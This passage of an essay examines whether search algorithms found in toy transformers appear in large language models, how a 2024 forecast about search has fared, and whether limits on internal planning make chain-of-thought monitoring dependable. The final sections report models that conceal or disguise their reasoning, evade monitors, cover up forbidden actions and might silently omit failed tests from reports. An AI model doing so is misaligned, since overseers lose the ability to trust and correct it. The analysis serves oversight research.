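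This is useful evidence, because a single edge now takes about a dozen tokens and the network has to find the two that matter. But nonsense words lack meaning, which is the main difference between language and a list of numbers. In the earlier example, the task was to prove that Alice, a mammal, can shiver. Someone choosing between "she has fur" and "she is warm-blooded" might pick the second without following any rules, because shivering has to do with body heat, whereas a nonsense word like "wumpus" gives no such clue.

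Saparov and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so the experiment can't show what a model that already knows English would do. They extracted path merging only from networks trained on number pairs. The networks trained on sentences had similar learning curves, but they may have searched differently.

Xu and colleagues accept that proofs and computer code, unlike their star graphs, often contain local clues that might let a model get around the difficulty. They still regard star graphs as a lower bound on difficulty because these are the cleanest case, and they find it informative that models fail even there.

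Path-finding on a star graph is easy in the sense that it takes few operations, all of the same kind. But training on star graphs doesn't reward a partly correct method, so the task could be harder to learn than a messier one whose hints reward partial progress. Failure on star graphs is therefore fairly weak evidence about how models would do on tasks that contain hints.

Pretraining is another difference, but its effect is smaller than one might expect. GPT-4o learned from 100 star graphs, compared with 100,000 for the small network, so it must have already had useful skills, such as reading a list of edges. Yet the fine-tuned language models went through the same two stages as the small network, first learning to name any neighbour of the centre and then, in some cases, to search. The language models failed only in the second stage, whereas the small network sometimes failed in the first.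 The same two stages appeared in a network with 1.6 million weights and in models thousands of times larger, which is the best evidence that the learning difficulty carries over.

### Do the algorithms carry over?

Brinkmann and colleagues wrote that their findings were specific to their model and that it was unclear whether language models use similar mechanisms. They also said that their results do not show that transformers can reason in general, but they expected the individual mechanisms to be useful for understanding larger models.

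There is some evidence that mechanisms found in toy planners could also occur in pretrained language models. The head that copies each edge's source onto its target resembles the "previous token heads" already found in those models. On register tokens, Brinkmann's group cite one study in which image models used some patches of a picture to store information about the whole picture, and another in which language models did better when extra tokens with no information followed the prompt. Neither study shows a language model storing partial paths, but both make it more plausible that one could.

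Saparov and colleagues suggested that if transformers also use path merging to reason about facts, the vector for each fact would hold the set of facts that follow from it. Suppose a language model reads the rules about mammals and then reads that Alice is a mammal. If it merges paths forwards, its activations at that point should contain "can shiver" and everything else that follows, whatever the question is. If it works backwards from the goal, "can shiver" should play no part until the question mentions it. The intervention that swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku revealed an intermediate fact but not a set of this kind.

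A common objection is that toy networks are too unlike language models. Saparov and colleagues used one attention head per layer, a separate slot in the vector for every token, and attention in both directions. Brinkmann and colleagues gave the two ends of an edge different tokens. Maltoni and Ferrara later used the same tokens for both ends without losing accuracy. When Saparov and colleagues switched to masked attention and learned token vectors, their networks had the same trouble with large graphs as before.

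These checks mostly concern how well the networks learn, not how they search. Saparov and colleagues did not extract the algorithm from their more realistic networks. Tokenizers also split many names in ordinary text into several tokens, so a model may have to combine those tokens before it can look anything up. Brinkmann's group chose a symbolic task partly to avoid this.

The choice of training graphs is a more serious problem, because it seems to strongly influence which algorithm a network learns. Small networks have learned to trace paths back from the goal in trees, to merge sets of reachable nodes in directed graphs, and to follow a stored map when the graph never changes. A language model's training text contains all of these structures and many others, so no single experiment can show which algorithm to expect. The algorithms found in small networks are better treated as hypotheses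 to test in larger ones.

### Taking larger models apart

Extracting an algorithm from a large model without such a hypothesis would take a great deal of computation. Saparov and colleagues' method tests each attention weight separately, and their six-layer network had about 98,000 weights per input. A model with 48 layers, 32 heads per layer and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 1.5 billion, and each test would require running a much larger network. Saparov and colleagues suggest finding mechanisms in small models and testing them separately in large ones.

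The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also moved away from seeking complete accounts of neural networks. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the year before the update, it turned towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of detail. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

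Several of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A team can postpone a project for such reasons without considering it hopeless. Still, these teams work at companies that build some of the largest models. If they no longer prioritise complete accounts, we are unlikely to get one soon of how a frontier model finds paths.

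According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), interpretability methods that had worked on artificially simple networks failed on real language models, and different teams mapping the same model got different results.

Some recent evidence is more encouraging. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. *I Can See Everything* (2026), a blog post that reviews the claim, calls it an important update but doubts that it means anyone will solve interpretability soon. Even if the estimate is right, knowing what each neuron does would not reveal the algorithm. To explain path-finding, researchers had to work out which positions copy from which others, and in what order.

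### The 2024 forecast about search

Saparov and colleagues found that adding weights did not help their networks, so they expected that making transformers larger would not give them robust search and planning abilities. They wrote that future transformers would not solve the search task with standard training, though they thought much larger models might still develop the ability. They also thought it might help to train on easier problems first or to use looped transformers, which reuse the same layers several times.

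For a single forward pass, the forecast has held up fairly well. GPT-4o managed star-graph branches only two nodes longer than the small network did, and GPT-5.4 got only a little further. But the newest model tested on star graphs dates from March 2026, and no published test has used the balanced graphs on the largest models. The limit may also be rising. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That comparison covers problem-solving in general, so it doesn't show how much further the model can look ahead in a graph.

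The forecast has done much worse for written reasoning. Models of late 2026 write long reasoning before they answer, and they solve problems that require a great deal of search, including open problems in mathematics:

- GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, as The Insider reported in *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI says the model also helped to solve several long-standing open problems.
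- The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, obtained with Claude and written in the proof-checking language Lean.
- Claude Fable 5.2 completed, largely on its own, a calculation about black holes in very small universes that had been too laborious for physicists to finish in 2003. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes this result.

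These successes count against the forecast because Saparov and colleagues were pessimistic about written search as well as search within the forward pass. They had trained networks to write out their search, and concluded that these networks still struggled on larger graphs "regardless of scale". But their networks had to learn written search from scratch, in a fixed format, whereas a language model can write down which options remain, return to its notes and check its work.

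Saparov and colleagues could fairly reply that their forecast was about standard training. They said alternative training approaches might be necessary, and AI companies now train models specifically to reason in writing, which is arguably such an approach. On this reading, larger models learned to search, but not through size alone. Public evidence doesn't show how much of the gain came from size and how much from the new training.

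They could also point out that they were asking for robust search, meaning correct answers on almost any graph. Solving a famous problem doesn't show that, because a model can try many approaches and needs only one to work. Mathematical problems also contain hints that random graphs lack. Both points are true, but the forecast would still have badly misled anyone who used it in 2024 to predict what AI systems would soon be able to do.

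### Does shallow planning make written reasoning safer to rely on?

Xu and colleagues draw a different lesson from the limits on internal planning. They think these limits strengthen the case for overseeing AI systems by reading their written reasoning. Their argument has four steps:

1. People or other AI systems can read a model's reasoning to stop harmful actions, notice signs of deception and find flaws in safety tests.
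2. This is dependable only if the model needs to write out its reasoning to succeed. If it merely tends to do so, training that rewards hiding or shortening the reasoning could remove the tendency. Xu and colleagues take this distinction from Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.
3. Within a forward pass, models can discover strategies of only a few steps, and larger models do only slightly better. Complex tasks therefore force models to write out their reasoning.
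4. When a task requires written reasoning, that reasoning tends to reflect how the model actually reaches its answer. Here they cite Emmons and colleagues' 2025 paper *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that models must write out their reasoning to solve complex tasks. A model that cannot discover a strategy from final answers alone may still be able to carry it out without writing. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after training on shorter branches, could solve branches longer than those it could learn from directly. Their implicit chain-of-thought experiment is a clearer case. The small network first learned to write out its search, then kept much of the ability as the researchers removed the written steps, so reasoning that people could read became hidden. A company that rewarded its models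 for shorter reasoning could cause something similar without intending to.

Xu and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether models need to write out their reasoning. In an appendix, they write that their work confirms that doing so is "a fundamental necessity". In the main text, they say that their results don't rule out deeper internal planning, and that long strategies "may need to be explicitly taught or externalized". The experiments support the main text's claim, which is less reassuring for monitoring because a model that is taught a strategy may not need to write it out.

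Xu and colleagues reply that the methods for teaching internal reasoning don't resemble how companies train frontier models. Those methods usually require knowing something about the computation in advance, such as how many steps it needs, whereas frontier training mostly optimises next-token prediction or explicit written reasoning. The small network also had limited capacity to internalise the written steps, especially with more than two branches. Where they could both prompt and fine-tune a model, prompting and fine-tuning reached similar depths, so they doubt that the limit will suddenly disappear in stronger models.

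This reply is reasonable but leaves some doubt. Fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting in every model where Xu and colleagues tried both, so GPT-5.4's result of seven, from prompting alone, is a lower bound on what it could learn. They also say it remains an open question whether similar limits apply outside planning.

Even a firm limit on how many steps a model can plan internally would only help against plans that need more steps than that. Deciding to leave a failed test out of a report might take one or two steps, which a model could easily do internally.

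A model also can't get around a depth limit by writing meaningless filler. Like the register tokens in the tree network, filler allows more parallel work but not a longer chain of dependent steps. If the chain is longer than the layers allow, some intermediate result has to pass through the text, though the model could disguise it from a reader.

By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting that monitoring had become harder. Anthropic's concern with Claude Mythos 5.2 is that more of the reasoning may never appear in the text, which Lindsey gives as a reason for developing tools that inspect a model's activations directly. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to conceal or disguise its reasoning on purpose, but cannot yet do so consistently on more complicated problems.

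That exception is roughly what Emmons and colleagues' argument would predict, since a model has less freedom to hide reasoning that it needs. But OpenAI also said that Astra was getting better at hiding what it had done. Two months later, as *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes, the company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. The blog post's author still expected monitors that could see both the model's actions and its reasoning to catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.
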